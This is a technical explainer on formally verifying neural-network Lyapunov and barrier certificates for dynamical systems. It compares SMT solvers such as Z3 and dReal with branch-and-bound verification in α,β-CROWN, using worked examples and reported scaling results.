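# Verifying neural network certificates with SMT solvers, branch-and-bound and Lipschitz grids, and why each method stops scaling

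## Neural certificates and what it takes to prove one

A neural certificate is a neural network that proves a property of a dynamical system, such as a robot, a vehicle or a power grid under automatic control. The network maps the system's state to a number. If those numbers satisfy certain inequalities at every state in some domain, a theorem guarantees that the system is stable, or that it never reaches an unsafe state. The network is only a candidate until the inequalities have been proved. Engineers train candidates on sampled states, which takes little compute. A separate program, called a verifier, must then prove the inequalities for all the states between the samples, which often takes a lot of compute.

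Lyapunov functions, the best-known type of certificate, date from the late nineteenth century, and for most of the time since then engineers designed them by hand, one system at a time. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022), a survey of the field, traces the idea of using a neural network instead to a 1994 paper and its practical use in robotics to 2018. A large enough network can approximate any continuous function, so the engineer no longer has to guess in advance whether the right certificate is, say, a polynomial of degree four, but the resulting function has very little algebraic structure to reason about.

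### Systems and networks

The state of a system is a list of n numbers, where n is the state dimension. For a pendulum n is 2 (angle and angular velocity); for a car model in the survey's case studies it is 7. In discrete time the system moves in steps, x(t+1) = f(x(t)). In continuous time the state changes smoothly, and f gives its rate of change, dx/dt = f(x). If a controller π picks an input for each state, the rule is f(x, π(x)), and π is often a neural network too. For short, f(x) denotes the whole closed loop, including the controller.

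Each layer of a network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants and applies an activation function to the results. ReLU(z) = max(0, z) keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so a ReLU neuron is either on or off at a given state. The network is affine over any set of states where no neuron switches (an activation region), so its graph consists of flat pieces that meet along creases. Tanh is a smooth S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, so it introduces no creases.

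The choice between tanh and ReLU depends mostly on the time model. Continuous-time theory generally uses the gradient ∇V, as Dawson and colleagues point out, so V has to be differentiable, which favours tanh. Discrete time requires only that V be continuous, and ReLU is common there. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) allows ReLU in continuous time too, by replacing the gradient condition with one on the upper Dini derivative, a one-sided rate of change of V in the direction the system is moving. This derivative exists at the creases in V and equals the ordinary derivative everywhere else.

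### The inequalities

A Lyapunov function V behaves like an energy. It is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and decreasing along every trajectory. In discrete time the last condition is V(f(x)) < V(x), and in continuous time it is ∇V(x)·f(x) < 0. Designers can often build the network so that positivity holds automatically, which leaves only the decrease condition to prove.

That condition has two problems. A trajectory can leave the domain while V is still falling, and nobody has checked the condition outside the domain. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) therefore certifies only the states in a box with V(x) below some threshold ρ, and also requires the next state to lie in the box. The second problem is at the equilibrium, where V cannot fall any further, so the strict inequality fails there and holds only barely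 nearby. In continuous time, Li and colleagues cut out a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium and verify the rest. This guarantee is a little weaker than full stability, because every trajectory from the certified set enters the small neighbourhood in finite time and stays there but need not settle at the equilibrium.

A barrier function h separates safe states from unsafe ones. In Li and colleagues' sign convention (Dawson and colleagues use the opposite one), the set where h(x) ≥ 0 contains every starting state and no unsafe state. Within this set, ∇h(x)·f(x) ≥ −αh(x) for some α > 0. On the boundary h is zero, so h cannot decrease there and no trajectory leaves the set. Inside the set, h may decrease, but no faster than αh(x).

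Random systems need a softer condition that limits the expected value of V, because V can rise by chance even under a good controller. A supermartingale is a function whose expected value at the next step is no higher than its current value. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) lists versions for many kinds of property. One of them, the reach-avoid supermartingale from *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022), bounds the probability of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state on the way.

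Verifying any of these certificates means proving that F(x) > 0 for every x in a domain, where F combines the certificate, the controller and the dynamics.

| Certificate | Time | F(x) | Where it must be positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov function | discrete | V(x) − V(f(x)) | away from the equilibrium |
| Lyapunov function | continuous | −∇V(x)·f(x) | away from the equilibrium |
| Barrier function | continuous | ∇h(x)·f(x) + αh(x) | where h(x) ≥ 0 |
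| Reach-avoid supermartingale | discrete, random | V(x) − expected V at the next step | outside the target, while V is below a threshold |

For barrier functions, F(x) ≥ 0 is enough, so a proof of the strict inequality covers it. Conditions that apply to only part of a box can also be stated over the whole box. "If V(x) < ρ then F(x) > 0" is equivalent to "F(x) > 0 or V(x) ≥ ρ" at every x in the box, and Li and colleagues give their verifier the second form.

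F is larger than the certificate. In the first row, V appears twice, and the second copy takes as input the output of the dynamics, which may include a neural network controller and sometimes a learned model of the physics. A verifier that can handle V alone may therefore still fail on F.

### Why zero training loss is not a proof

Training evaluates the certificate conditions at only a finite set of states. Dawson and colleagues write the loss as a weighted sum over the conditions, where a condition F(x) ≥ 0 contributes the average of max(−F(x), 0) over N random states. A sample that satisfies the inequality contributes zero, so the loss is zero once all N samples satisfy every condition. The survey uses 10,000 samples for a pendulum and 100,000 for a satellite with six state variables, which is fewer than a grid with seven points per axis would have. Dawson and colleagues state that zero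 loss on such a set is statistical evidence, not a guarantee.

Passing a random sampling test can be weak evidence that a candidate certificate is valid. If the candidate violates its condition on one hundred-thousandth of the domain, 10,000 random samples will all miss the violation about 90% of the time.

A tiny violation can also cause a large error in the conclusion. Consider the one-variable system x(t+1) = x − x(|x| − 0.6)² for x between −1 and 1, with the candidate V(x) = |x|. Here F(x) = |x|(|x| − 0.6)², which is positive everywhere except at the equilibrium 0 and at ±0.6. Random sampling will essentially never land on those points, so the loss is zero for any number of samples. But ±0.6 are also equilibria, and a system that starts at 0.9 moves down towards 0.6 and never reaches 0. The violation occurs at only two isolated points, yet the stability claim is false for every starting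 state with |x| ≥ 0.6, which is 40% of the range.

### The learner-verifier loop

The usual remedy is counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS). A learner trains a candidate on samples, and a verifier searches the whole domain for a counterexample, a state at which the candidate violates one of its inequalities. If the verifier finds one, the learner adds it to the samples and trains again.

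*Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (Abate, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example with the two-variable system dx/dt = −x + xy, dy/dt = −y on a disc of radius 100. The network has two hidden neurons with a squaring activation. The first candidate satisfied the conditions at every sample, but the verifier found a state where it failed. The second satisfied them at the original samples and at that state, but the verifier found another failure elsewhere. No counterexample existed for the third candidate, so it became a certificate.

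Yarbrough and colleagues use the same system to show how bad an early candidate can be. Their candidate, a ReLU network with eight hidden neurons, divides a square of side 20 into 16 activation regions, ten of which contain violations.

Abate and colleagues found that a learner given one counterexample at a time tends to overfit it, and the verifier then returns a long series of nearby counterexamples. To prevent this, they add random points from around each counterexample to the training data. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) describes the same technique in a loop that retrains the controller together with the certificate.

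The loop has weaknesses that better sampling does not fix. Li and colleagues report that it typically needs a specially designed starting point, and that the network it produces may be hard to verify. Part of the difficulty is the margin, the amount by which F exceeds zero. The loop stops increasing F once F is positive, and a candidate that only just satisfies its condition needs much finer checking than one with a larger margin.

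### Verdicts, soundness and completeness

A verifier can return three answers: verified, falsified (with a counterexample), or unknown. It is sound if it never accepts an invalid candidate, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every case correctly. Soundness is essential because an unsound verifier, like sampling, cannot prove that a candidate is valid. Completeness is a matter of degree in practice, because every run has a time limit.

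α,β-CROWN, the verifier in Li and colleagues' tutorial, shows how the pieces fit together. It starts with a gradient-based search for counterexamples, which can refute a candidate but can never prove one. Next comes a single quick computation of bounds on F over the whole domain. This step is sound but incomplete: if the lower bound is above zero the proof is done, and if it is below zero nothing follows, since the bound may simply be loose. Only then does the program begin to split the domain into smaller boxes, the stage that Li and colleagues call the complete verifier. When the time runs out, the answer is unknown.

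An "unknown" result is not evidence against the candidate certificate. A counterexample does refute the candidate, but the system may still be stable, and a different function may prove it.

Bounding and splitting can continue forever around the resting point at 0.6. F is exactly zero there, so no sound lower bound on a box containing 0.6 can be positive, however small the box, and the search finds a counterexample only if it tests exactly 0.6. A method that solves F(x) ≤ 0 algebraically finds the point immediately.

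The synthesis loop can be incomplete even when its verifier is complete. In *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models*, Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate (2020) claim that their loop is sound but explicitly do not claim that it is complete, because it may never terminate. If the network is too small to express any valid certificate, or the system lacks the property being proved, the loop keeps producing candidates and counterexamples until someone stops it.

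### Three methods and one example

Verifiers for neural certificates mostly rely on one of three methods:

- An SMT solver takes the formula "some x in the domain has F(x) ≤ 0" and decides whether it has a solution; if it has none, the candidate is a certificate.
- Branch-and-bound computes a lower bound on F over a region and splits the region wherever that bound is not above zero.
- Discretisation evaluates F at the points of a grid and uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast F can change, to cover the cells around them.

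Dawson and colleagues also describe a statistical approach, which checks the certificate at many sampled states. It needs the least computation of all the methods, but it guarantees only with high probability that the certificate is valid.

A very small problem is enough to compare the three. The system has one variable, which halves at every step: x(t+1) = x/2. The candidate is a ReLU network with two hidden neurons,

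V(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|.

The task is to prove that

F(x) = V(x) − V(x/2) > 0 for 0.1 ≤ |x| ≤ 1.

The gap around zero is the excluded neighbourhood of the equilibrium. Since V appears twice, a verifier must handle four ReLU neurons: ReLU(x), ReLU(−x), ReLU(x/2) and ReLU(−x/2). A person can settle the question in a line of algebra, but a general-purpose verifier has to use a procedure that would work equally well on a network nobody can simplify.

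The problem extends to n variables. Each variable halves at every step, V(x) is the largest of the |x_i|, and the domain is the set of states where V(x) lies between 0.1 and 1. ReLU networks can compute this V too, because max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a).

### Two ways for the problem to grow

Scaling up a certificate can mean enlarging the network or raising the state dimension n. The network can grow while n stays fixed. For example, a network with a thousand neurons can compute |x| just as the two-neuron one does, and n is still 1. Raising n enlarges the domain itself. If it takes 20 cells to cover one axis finely enough, it takes 400 for two variables and 64 million for six. In the n-variable example the network also has to grow, but only roughly in proportion to n, while the number of cells grows exponentially.

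According to Dawson and colleagues, the computation required by SMT solvers and the related mixed-integer programming typically grows exponentially with the number of neurons, while for grids it grows with the number of dimensions. Their survey reports that by 2022, mixed-integer programming had verified certificates with 16 neurons and SMT solvers had verified certificates with up to 30. They knew of no effective method for networks of more than about 100 neurons. Those limits have since been surpassed, mostly because bound computations run well on graphics processors, and α,β-CROWN can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

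There are theoretical reasons to expect verification to become harder as either depth or state dimension grows. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) note in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that the number of affine pieces in a ReLU network can grow like w to the power (ℓ − 1)n, where ℓ is the number of layers (counting the output layer), w is the maximum number of neurons in each hidden layer and n is the number of inputs. Depth and state dimension are both in the exponent, and fixing one of them does not make the problem easy. Froese and colleagues prove that, under a standard assumption, no algorithm for networks with a single hidden layer has a running time whose exponent is independent of n. For deep networks, deciding whether the output is ever positive is NP-hard even with a single input variable.

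*Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that verification is coNP-hard even for one hidden layer and one output. Yarbrough and colleagues prove that checking a ReLU Lyapunov function is coNP-complete. Roughly, one short counterexample is enough to refute any bad candidate, but nobody knows how to give every good candidate a short proof, and most complexity theorists doubt it is possible.

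Froese and colleagues also argue that listing all the affine pieces is essentially the best possible algorithm, but they assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long the satisfiability problem 3-SAT must take. Their argument no longer holds, because Anthropic and OpenAI posted proofs in October 2026 that the hypothesis is false. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports that a simpler refutation followed within a month. The NP- and coNP-hardness results do not depend on the hypothesis, but they concern the worst case, and a network trained to be easy to verify may be far from it.

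## Lyapunov networks checked with the SMT solvers Z3 and dReal

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver looks for values that make a logical formula true. For a certificate, the formula is "some x in the domain has F(x) ≤ 0", so any solution is a counterexample, and the answer "unsatisfiable" proves the candidate valid.

An "unsatisfiable" result from an SMT solver counts as a proof, unlike most failed searches. The solver discards a set of states only after deducing that none of them can satisfy the formula, and it returns "unsatisfiable" only after discarding the whole domain. Abate and colleagues treat the result as equivalent to an analytical proof.

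### DPLL(T) on the running example

Most SMT solvers, including Microsoft's Z3, use the DPLL(T) scheme. DPLL is an algorithm for true-or-false formulas that Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland developed in the 1960s, and T stands for the theory, which here is arithmetic on real numbers. The scheme splits the work between a SAT solver, which handles only true-or-false variables, and a theory solver, which handles only lists of inequalities that must all hold at once.

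1. The program replaces each inequality in the formula with a true-or-false variable.
2. The SAT solver looks for an assignment that makes the resulting formula true. If there is none, the answer is "unsatisfiable".
3. The theory solver collects the inequalities behind that assignment and checks whether any real numbers satisfy all of them. If some do, they solve the original formula.
4. If none do, the theory solver returns a few inequalities that contradict each other. The SAT solver adds a rule forbidding that combination, and the program goes back to step 2.

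Practical solvers also run step 3 on partial assignments, so they can find a contradiction before every variable has a value.

ReLU networks fit this scheme well because each neuron can be written as an "or" of two cases. Either its input is at least zero and it outputs the input, or its input is negative and it outputs zero. Once the SAT solver has picked a case for every neuron, the network is affine, and the theory solver only has to handle linear inequalities.

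In the running example, x halves at every step, V(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and the solver looks for a state with 0.1 ≤ |x| ≤ 1 and V(x) − V(x/2) ≤ 0. The formula contains four neurons: A = ReLU(x), B = ReLU(−x), C = ReLU(x/2) and D = ReLU(−x/2). They have 16 on-off patterns, of which only two occur in the domain. One possible run takes eight checks:

| Check | Statuses | Contradiction | Patterns it eliminates |
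|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A on, B on | x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0 leave only x = 0, outside the domain | 4 |
| 2 | A off, B off | x < 0 and x > 0 | 4 |
| 3 | A on, C off | x ≥ 0 and x < 0 | 2 |
| 4 | A off, C on | x < 0 and x ≥ 0 | 2 |
| 5 | B on, D off | x ≤ 0 and x > 0 | 1 |
| 6 | B off, D on | x > 0 and x ≤ 0 | 1 |
| 7 | A and C on, B and D off | F(x) = x/2 ≤ 0, but x ≥ 0.1 | 1 |
| 8 | B and D on, A and C off | F(x) = −x/2 ≤ 0, but x ≤ −0.1 | 1 |

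The first six checks establish which patterns can occur, and only the last two involve the Lyapunov condition. The solver needs eight checks rather than 16 because a contradiction between two neurons eliminates every pattern that contains it. Forty neurons have about a trillion patterns, so a solver relies heavily on contradictions that involve only a few neurons. A trained network is not guaranteed to have them, and in the worst case the number of checks grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

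### Squaring networks and exact algebra

Abate and colleagues avoided on-off patterns altogether in 2020 by using the squaring activation. If the dynamics are polynomial, V is then a polynomial and so is its rate of change, which they write V̇(x) = ∇V(x)·f(x). The condition to prove is

for every x in the domain except 0: V̇(x) < 0 and V(x) > 0.

V(0) = 0 needs no check, because the network has no constant terms and squaring maps zero to zero. The negation is

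for some x in the domain except 0: V̇(x) ≥ 0 or V(x) ≤ 0.

An "or" is satisfiable exactly when at least one half is, so Abate and colleagues send the halves to Z3 as separate, smaller queries. If Z3 returns "unsatisfiable" for both, V is a certificate. Each query is a short list of polynomial inequalities with almost no Boolean logic, so the theory solver does nearly all the work.

Exact solvers for polynomials work by eliminating variables. The two-variable system from the previous section, dx/dt = −x + xy and dy/dt = −y, shows how. With the hand-picked candidate V = x² + y², the rate of change is −2x² + 2x²y − 2y², so a counterexample is a state other than the origin with

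−y² + x²y − x² ≥ 0.

For a fixed x this is a quadratic in y, and its discriminant, x⁴ − 4x², determines whether it has real roots. The discriminant is zero at x = −2, 0 and 2, which divide the x-axis into four intervals. The number of roots cannot change inside an interval, so checking one value of x is enough for the whole interval. At x = 1 the quadratic is negative for every y, so there is no counterexample with x between 0 and 2, and the same holds between −2 and 0. At x = 0 the only solution is y = 0, which is the equilibrium. At x = 3 there are counterexamples, such as y = 2. Seven samples (one per interval and the three dividing points) therefore cover the whole plane, and they show that V proves stability on a disc of radius 2, right up to the equilibrium.

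This procedure becomes slow because eliminating a variable raises the degree of the polynomials. Eliminating one variable from polynomials of degree d can produce polynomials of degree about d², and every pair of polynomials in the formula can add another. With n variables, the solver may have to eliminate n − 1 of them, so the degree can reach d to the power 2^(n−1). Starting from degree 5, the degree can reach 25 with two variables, 625 with three and more than 10²² with six.

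The full version of the method, cylindrical algebraic decomposition, dates from 1975. Z3 is designed to avoid most of it by picking values for the variables one at a time and eliminating variables only to explain why a choice has failed. This often helps a great deal, but the worst case remains doubly exponential in n.

Abate and colleagues measured how long their whole loop, training included, took on this system for different networks and domains. These are some of their times in seconds:

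| Hidden neurons | Radius 10 | Radius 100 | Radius 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06 | 3.68 | timeout |
| 10 | 0.23 | 3.03 | 72.09 |
| 50 | 1.63 | 11.46 | 12.01 |
| 200 | 11.41 | 119.40 | 371.65 |
| 5, then 2 | 0.56 | timeout | timeout |
| 10, then 5 | 2.28 | 222.12 | timeout |
| 100, then 50 | 9.74 | timeout | timeout |

One layer of squaring neurons in two variables computes ax² + bxy + cy² however wide it is. The 200-neuron network therefore reduces to the same three coefficients as a two-neuron one, although it has far more neurons than the 30 that Dawson and colleagues gave as the SMT record two years later. A second layer raises V from degree 2 to degree 4, and V̇ from degree 3 to degree 5. The network with a layer of five neurons and then a layer of two timed out on a disc where the 200-neuron network succeeded. The solver may not have caused every timeout, since Abate and colleagues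 say that learning with several layers also needs work.

Their separate verification times show the effect of degree more directly. They tested two systems with three variables, both on the part of a ball of radius 1,000 where no variable is negative. Z3 took 0.29 seconds to verify the system with dynamics of degree 3 and 33.11 seconds to verify the one with dynamics of degree 4. Verification took more than 99% of the total time for the degree-4 system, compared with 11% and 28% for the two systems with two variables. These results agree with the theory's prediction, but they are four examples rather than a scaling study.

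### dReal and δ-satisfiability

A tanh network is not a polynomial, and neither is a pendulum, whose dynamics contain a sine. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, point out that once sine enters the formula, the problem is undecidable: no program can answer every such question correctly. They proposed to settle for a slightly weaker answer. The user picks a small positive number δ, and the solver returns one of two results:

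- "unsatisfiable": the formula has no solution;
- "δ-satisfiable": the formula has a solution after each inequality has been loosened by δ.

For a certificate, the loosened version of F(x) ≤ 0 is F(x) ≤ δ. If F is above δ everywhere, the solver must return "unsatisfiable". If F is zero or negative somewhere, it must return "δ-satisfiable". If the smallest value of F lies between 0 and δ, the solver may correctly return either answer. "Unsatisfiable" is therefore always a proof, but "δ-satisfiable" may be a false alarm about a valid certificate with a small margin.

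Gao and colleagues proved that this weaker problem is decidable on a bounded domain. To decide whether f(x) = 0 has a solution, they lay a grid over the domain so fine that f changes by less than δ/4 between any state and some grid point near it. They then compute f at every grid point with an error below δ/8. If any computed value has absolute value below δ/2, then |f| < δ at that point, and the answer is "δ-satisfiable". Otherwise, |f| is at least 3δ/8 at every grid point and therefore more than δ/8 everywhere, so the answer is "unsatisfiable".

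Gao and colleagues show that the problem is NP-complete for formulas built from addition, multiplication, exponentials and sines, which is still hard but much better than undecidable.

dReal, which Gao and others built on this theory, uses interval constraint propagation because evaluating such a grid in full would be impractical. It works on boxes, which consist of one interval for each variable, and computes an interval guaranteed to contain every value a function takes on the box. It then alternates between pruning, which removes parts of a box that cannot contain a solution, and branching, which halves a box when pruning makes no more progress.

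Gao and colleagues give a simple example of pruning. Suppose x − y² = 0, with x between 1 and 2 and y between 0 and 4. For y between 2 and 4, y² is between 4 and 16, so x − y² is between −15 and −2 and cannot be zero. The solver therefore shortens the interval for y to [0, 2]. If pruning empties every box, the solver returns "unsatisfiable". If a box survives until it is smaller than a preset size, the solver returns "δ-satisfiable". For formulas with "or" in them, a SAT solver picks which inequalities to test, as in DPLL(T), and interval constraint propagation acts as the theory solver.

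For an example with branching, Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2025), in *A general framework for verification and control of dynamical models*, offer a network with two tanh neurons,

g(x) = tanh(2 − 2x) − 3 tanh(1 − x) + 3/2,

and ask whether g(x) < 0 for some x ≥ 0. For x ≥ 1 the first term is at least −1 and the second is at least 0, so g is at least 0.5 and one evaluation is enough. The interval from 0 to 1 takes more work:

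| Box | Lower bound on g | Result |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | −0.78 | split |
| [0.5, 1] | 0.11 | discard |
| [0, 0.5] | −0.02 | split |
| [0, 0.25] | 0.12 | discard |
| [0.25, 0.5] | 0.36 | discard |

No box remains, so g is never negative for x ≥ 0.

dReal can also record its reasoning. According to *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014), it produces logical proofs of its answers that an interactive theorem prover can check, so the user need not trust dReal's own code.

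### Why tanh networks need so many boxes

The smallest value of g on [0, 1] is about 0.18, but the first lower bound in the table is −0.78. The whole gap arises because x appears twice in g. The term tanh(2 − 2x) is lowest at x = 1, and −3 tanh(1 − x) is lowest at x = 0, so adding their intervals combines the two minimums as if x could be 0 and 1 at once. Smaller boxes reduce the error because the two values of x are then closer together.

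Lyapunov conditions in continuous time repeat whole neurons as well as variables. Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, illustrate their query with a single neuron, V = tanh(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + b), and the dynamics dx₁/dt = −x₂² and dx₂/dt = sin(x₁). Write s for 1 − tanh²(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + b), the slope of tanh at that input. Then

V̇ = −a₁ s x₂² + a₂ s sin(x₁).

Since s is positive, the sign of V̇ depends only on a₂ sin(x₁) − a₁x₂². If a₁ = a₂ = 1 and b = 0, then V̇ is negative throughout the box with x₁ between 0.1 and 0.2 and x₂ between 0.5 and 1.5, because sin(x₁) is below 0.2 and x₂² is at least 0.25. But interval arithmetic on the formula as written gives an upper bound of +0.11, because it uses s = 0.71 in the positive term and s = 0.125 in the negative one. The solver therefore has to split a box that contains no violation. Factoring out s would avoid this, but a network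 with many neurons has no common factor.

Depth makes this worse. A neuron in the second layer receives a weighted sum of first-layer outputs, and interval arithmetic adds up their widths even when the outputs mostly cancel. Ten inputs whose intervals are 0.1 wide, with weights of 1 and −1, give an interval of width 1. The next layer starts from intervals that are already too wide. Written out in full, a tanh network with two layers of 30 neurons contains 900 first-layer tanh terms. Every state variable appears in each of them, and the gradient adds more copies.

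Splitting eventually removes the slack, but halving a box along each of its n axes produces 2ⁿ boxes, which means four for two variables and 64 for six. A larger network tends to need more rounds of halving, and a higher state dimension makes each round take more computation.

### The problem at the equilibrium

Near the equilibrium, V̇ is close to zero even for a valid Lyapunov function. If V̇ = −‖x‖² and δ = 0.01, every state within 0.1 of the equilibrium satisfies the loosened condition V̇ ≥ −0.01, so dReal can return any of these states as a counterexample. A smaller δ shrinks this region but does not remove it.

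Chang and colleagues cut the region out. They ask dReal for a state with

x₁² + … + xₙ² ≥ ε and (V(x) ≤ 0 or V̇(x) ≥ 0),

and keep δ much smaller than ε. They argue that disturbances inside so small a ball are physically insignificant. False alarms outside it do no harm to correctness, because the learner just treats them as extra samples. They can still waste time: Edwards and colleagues warn that, because of them, the learner-verifier loop may never finish even when the candidate is valid.

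Liu, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Neural Lyapunov Functions*, treated the missing region as a gap in the earlier proofs and tried to close it. Their follow-up tool, described in *LyZNet* (2024), uses two Lyapunov functions: a quadratic one near the equilibrium and a neural network further out.

Near the equilibrium the system is almost linear. Write it as dx/dt = Ax + g(x), where the remainder g shrinks faster than x does. If the linear part is stable, a standard matrix equation, PA + AᵀP = −Q, yields a quadratic Lyapunov function V_P(x) = xᵀPx for it. For the full system,

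V̇_P = −xᵀQx + 2xᵀPg(x),

which is negative as long as 2xᵀPg(x) ≤ r‖x‖², where r is slightly below the smallest eigenvalue of Q. This inequality is true near the equilibrium, but both sides vanish there, so dReal still returns a false counterexample.

LyZNet therefore gives dReal a different inequality. By the mean value theorem, g(x) is at most ‖x‖ times the largest value of its derivative Dg on the line from 0 to x. Dividing both sides by ‖x‖² leaves the condition

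2‖P·Dg(x)‖ ≤ r.

At the equilibrium Dg is zero, so the left side is 0 and the right side is still r. The margin no longer disappears.

The one-variable system dx/dt = −x + x³, an example from Liu and colleagues (2023), shows the difference. Its equilibrium at 0 attracts every state between −1 and 1. With V_P = x² and r = 1.9, the original inequality is 2x⁴ ≤ 1.9x². It holds up to |x| = 0.97, but dReal cannot confirm it near zero. The replacement, 6x² ≤ 1.9, is easier to check because it has a margin of 1.9 at zero, but it holds only up to |x| = 0.56 and so covers a smaller region.

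The network can take over from there. LyZNet has dReal prove two statements about the network W, for thresholds c₁ < c₂ and a small positive ε:

- wherever c₁ ≤ W(x) ≤ c₂, W falls at a rate of at least ε;
- wherever W(x) ≤ c₁, the state lies in the region that the quadratic function has already certified.

A further check confirms that the set with W(x) ≤ c₂ does not touch the edge of the domain. From any state in that set, W falls until the system enters the region of the quadratic function V_P, which guarantees convergence to the equilibrium. This proves full asymptotic stability without checking the network's decrease at the equilibrium. Z3 also gives this result, but dReal with an excluded ball does not.

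### Network sizes and state dimensions

All the results in the table below date from before 2025, and the problems are small by today's standards.

| Work | Solver | Networks | State variables | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abate and colleagues | Z3 | up to 200 squaring neurons in one layer | 2 to 3 | up to 372 s, whole loop |
| Chang and colleagues | dReal | two layers of tanh neurons | 2 to 6 | 0.2 to 458 s, checking only |
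| Fossil 2.0 | Z3, dReal or cvc5 | up to 16 neurons per layer | 2 to 3, and one case with 8 | 0.2 to 124 s on average, whole loop |
| Liu and colleagues, LyZNet | dReal | two layers of 30 neurons | 2 | 442 to 3,375 s, checking only |

Chang and colleagues train the controller and the Lyapunov function together. dReal took 0.6 seconds to check an inverted pendulum and 0.2 seconds to check a vehicle following a path, both with two state variables. It took 458 seconds for a two-link balancing robot with four variables and 51 seconds for a hovering ducted fan with six. The fan is the largest system in the table with a genuinely nonlinear network. Chang and colleagues slightly relaxed the conditions for the robot and the fan to avoid numerical problems in dReal, so only the two-variable results prove the original conditions outside the ball.

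The domains were also small. For the robot, the certificate covers states within 0.5 of the equilibrium. When Abate and colleagues ran the same method on their own polynomial systems, it succeeded up to radius 1 and timed out on anything larger. Still, Chang and colleagues report regions 300% to 600% larger than a standard linear controller's across the four examples.

*Fossil 2.0* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) turned the learner-verifier loop into a general tool for seven kinds of property, including safety and reaching a target. The user chooses the solver, and the tool removes a ball around the equilibrium only when a Lyapunov check uses dReal. Most of its 17 test systems have two or three state variables. The eight-variable system is easier than its size suggests, because all ten neurons have a linear activation and the barrier function is therefore linear in the state. Even so,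 the loop took 124 seconds on average, 32 of them on learning, and failed in three of ten runs.

Solver time also varied widely between candidates. On one system with three variables and a network of eight squaring neurons, ten runs that differed only in their random starting points took between 1.3 and 312 seconds, of which learning took at most 0.04 seconds. Some runs probably needed more rounds of the loop than others, but an engineer could not have predicted how long a run would take from the size of the problem.

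Training often produces coefficients as small as 10⁻⁸, which slow the solver down, so Fossil rounds the network's coefficients before the check. The proof then applies to the rounded network. When the solver returns a counterexample, Fossil also follows the gradient to states where the violation is worse and adds those to the training data. On one safety problem, the original Fossil succeeded in one run out of ten and took 100 seconds, while version 2.0 succeeded in all ten and took 7 seconds on average. Edwards and colleagues credit a better loss function, better communication between learner and verifier, and leaner code, and do not mention a faster solver.

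Problem and network sizes had hardly changed by 2025. That year, Edwards and colleagues published a general framework and tested it on 26 problems, again with two, three or eight state variables and networks of at most 16 neurons per layer.

LyZNet trains networks to solve Zubov's equation in order to certify more of the state space. The equation's exact solution is below 1 at exactly those states from which the system returns to the equilibrium, so a good approximation has level sets close to the true boundary of this region. For a model of two connected power generators, LyZNet certified 82% of the region, compared with 19% for a sum-of-squares polynomial, the traditional computational method. For the Van der Pol equation, a standard oscillator, the advantage was only 94.8% to 94.1%, but it widened to 85% to 71% when Liu and colleagues made the equation stiffer. In their tests on the oscillator,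 Fossil 2.0 certified a smaller region than LyZNet did with a plain quadratic function.

Verifying these larger regions with dReal on a 2020 laptop without a graphics processor took 973 and 442 seconds for the two oscillators and 3,375 seconds for the generators. Training took roughly 500 seconds for each system, and all three have only two state variables. Part of the verification time went to searching for the largest thresholds, since each new threshold requires another call to dReal.

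LyZNet's one example with ten variables uses quadratic functions, so it shows the effect of state dimension separately from that of network size. dReal checked the whole system in 0.19 seconds when each variable ranged from −1 to 1, and in 4.3 seconds when the range was −4 to 4. With a range of −10 to 10, it had not finished after 12 hours. That domain is two and a half times as wide as the previous one, which in ten dimensions gives it about 9,500 times the volume. Splitting the system into five two-variable parts and treating the connections between them separately brought the time down to 2 seconds. Liu and colleagues also tried neural networks on this system, but could verify them only after restricting the networks' complexity, and the certified regions were smaller than those from the quadratic functions.

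## Neural controllers checked by branch-and-bound with α,β-CROWN

Interval arithmetic gives loose bounds because it treats terms that depend on the same state as independent. α,β-CROWN bounds each term by linear functions of the state, so terms that share a variable can partly cancel. Computing these bounds mostly involves matrix multiplication, which a graphics processor (GPU) can do for thousands of boxes at once. Since 2024, researchers have used this method to verify neural controllers for systems with six and eight state variables, although the networks are still small.

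### Computing one linear bound

α,β-CROWN represents F as a computation graph, in which each node is an elementary operation that takes the results of earlier nodes as its inputs. For the discrete-time Lyapunov condition

F(x) = V(x) − V(f(x, π(x))),

the graph has two branches, and both start from x. One consists of V alone. The other passes through the controller π, the dynamics f and another copy of V, and a final subtraction joins the two branches. The sine in a pendulum's dynamics is a node like any other, so F can mix neural networks with physics.

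Sums and matrix multiplications are already linear. For every other node, the program needs a linear relaxation: one linear function below the node's output and one above it, valid over the whole range of inputs that the node can receive. For a ReLU neuron whose input z lies between l and u, there are three cases:

- If u ≤ 0, the neuron is off and both functions are 0.
- If l ≥ 0, the neuron is on and both functions are z.
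- If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable. The upper line joins the endpoints of the graph, u(z − l)/(u − l), and the lower line is αz for any α between 0 and 1.

The relaxation is exact in the first two cases, so only unstable neurons cause errors. With l = −1 and u = 3, the upper line is 0.75(z + 1), which is 0.75 too high at z = 0.

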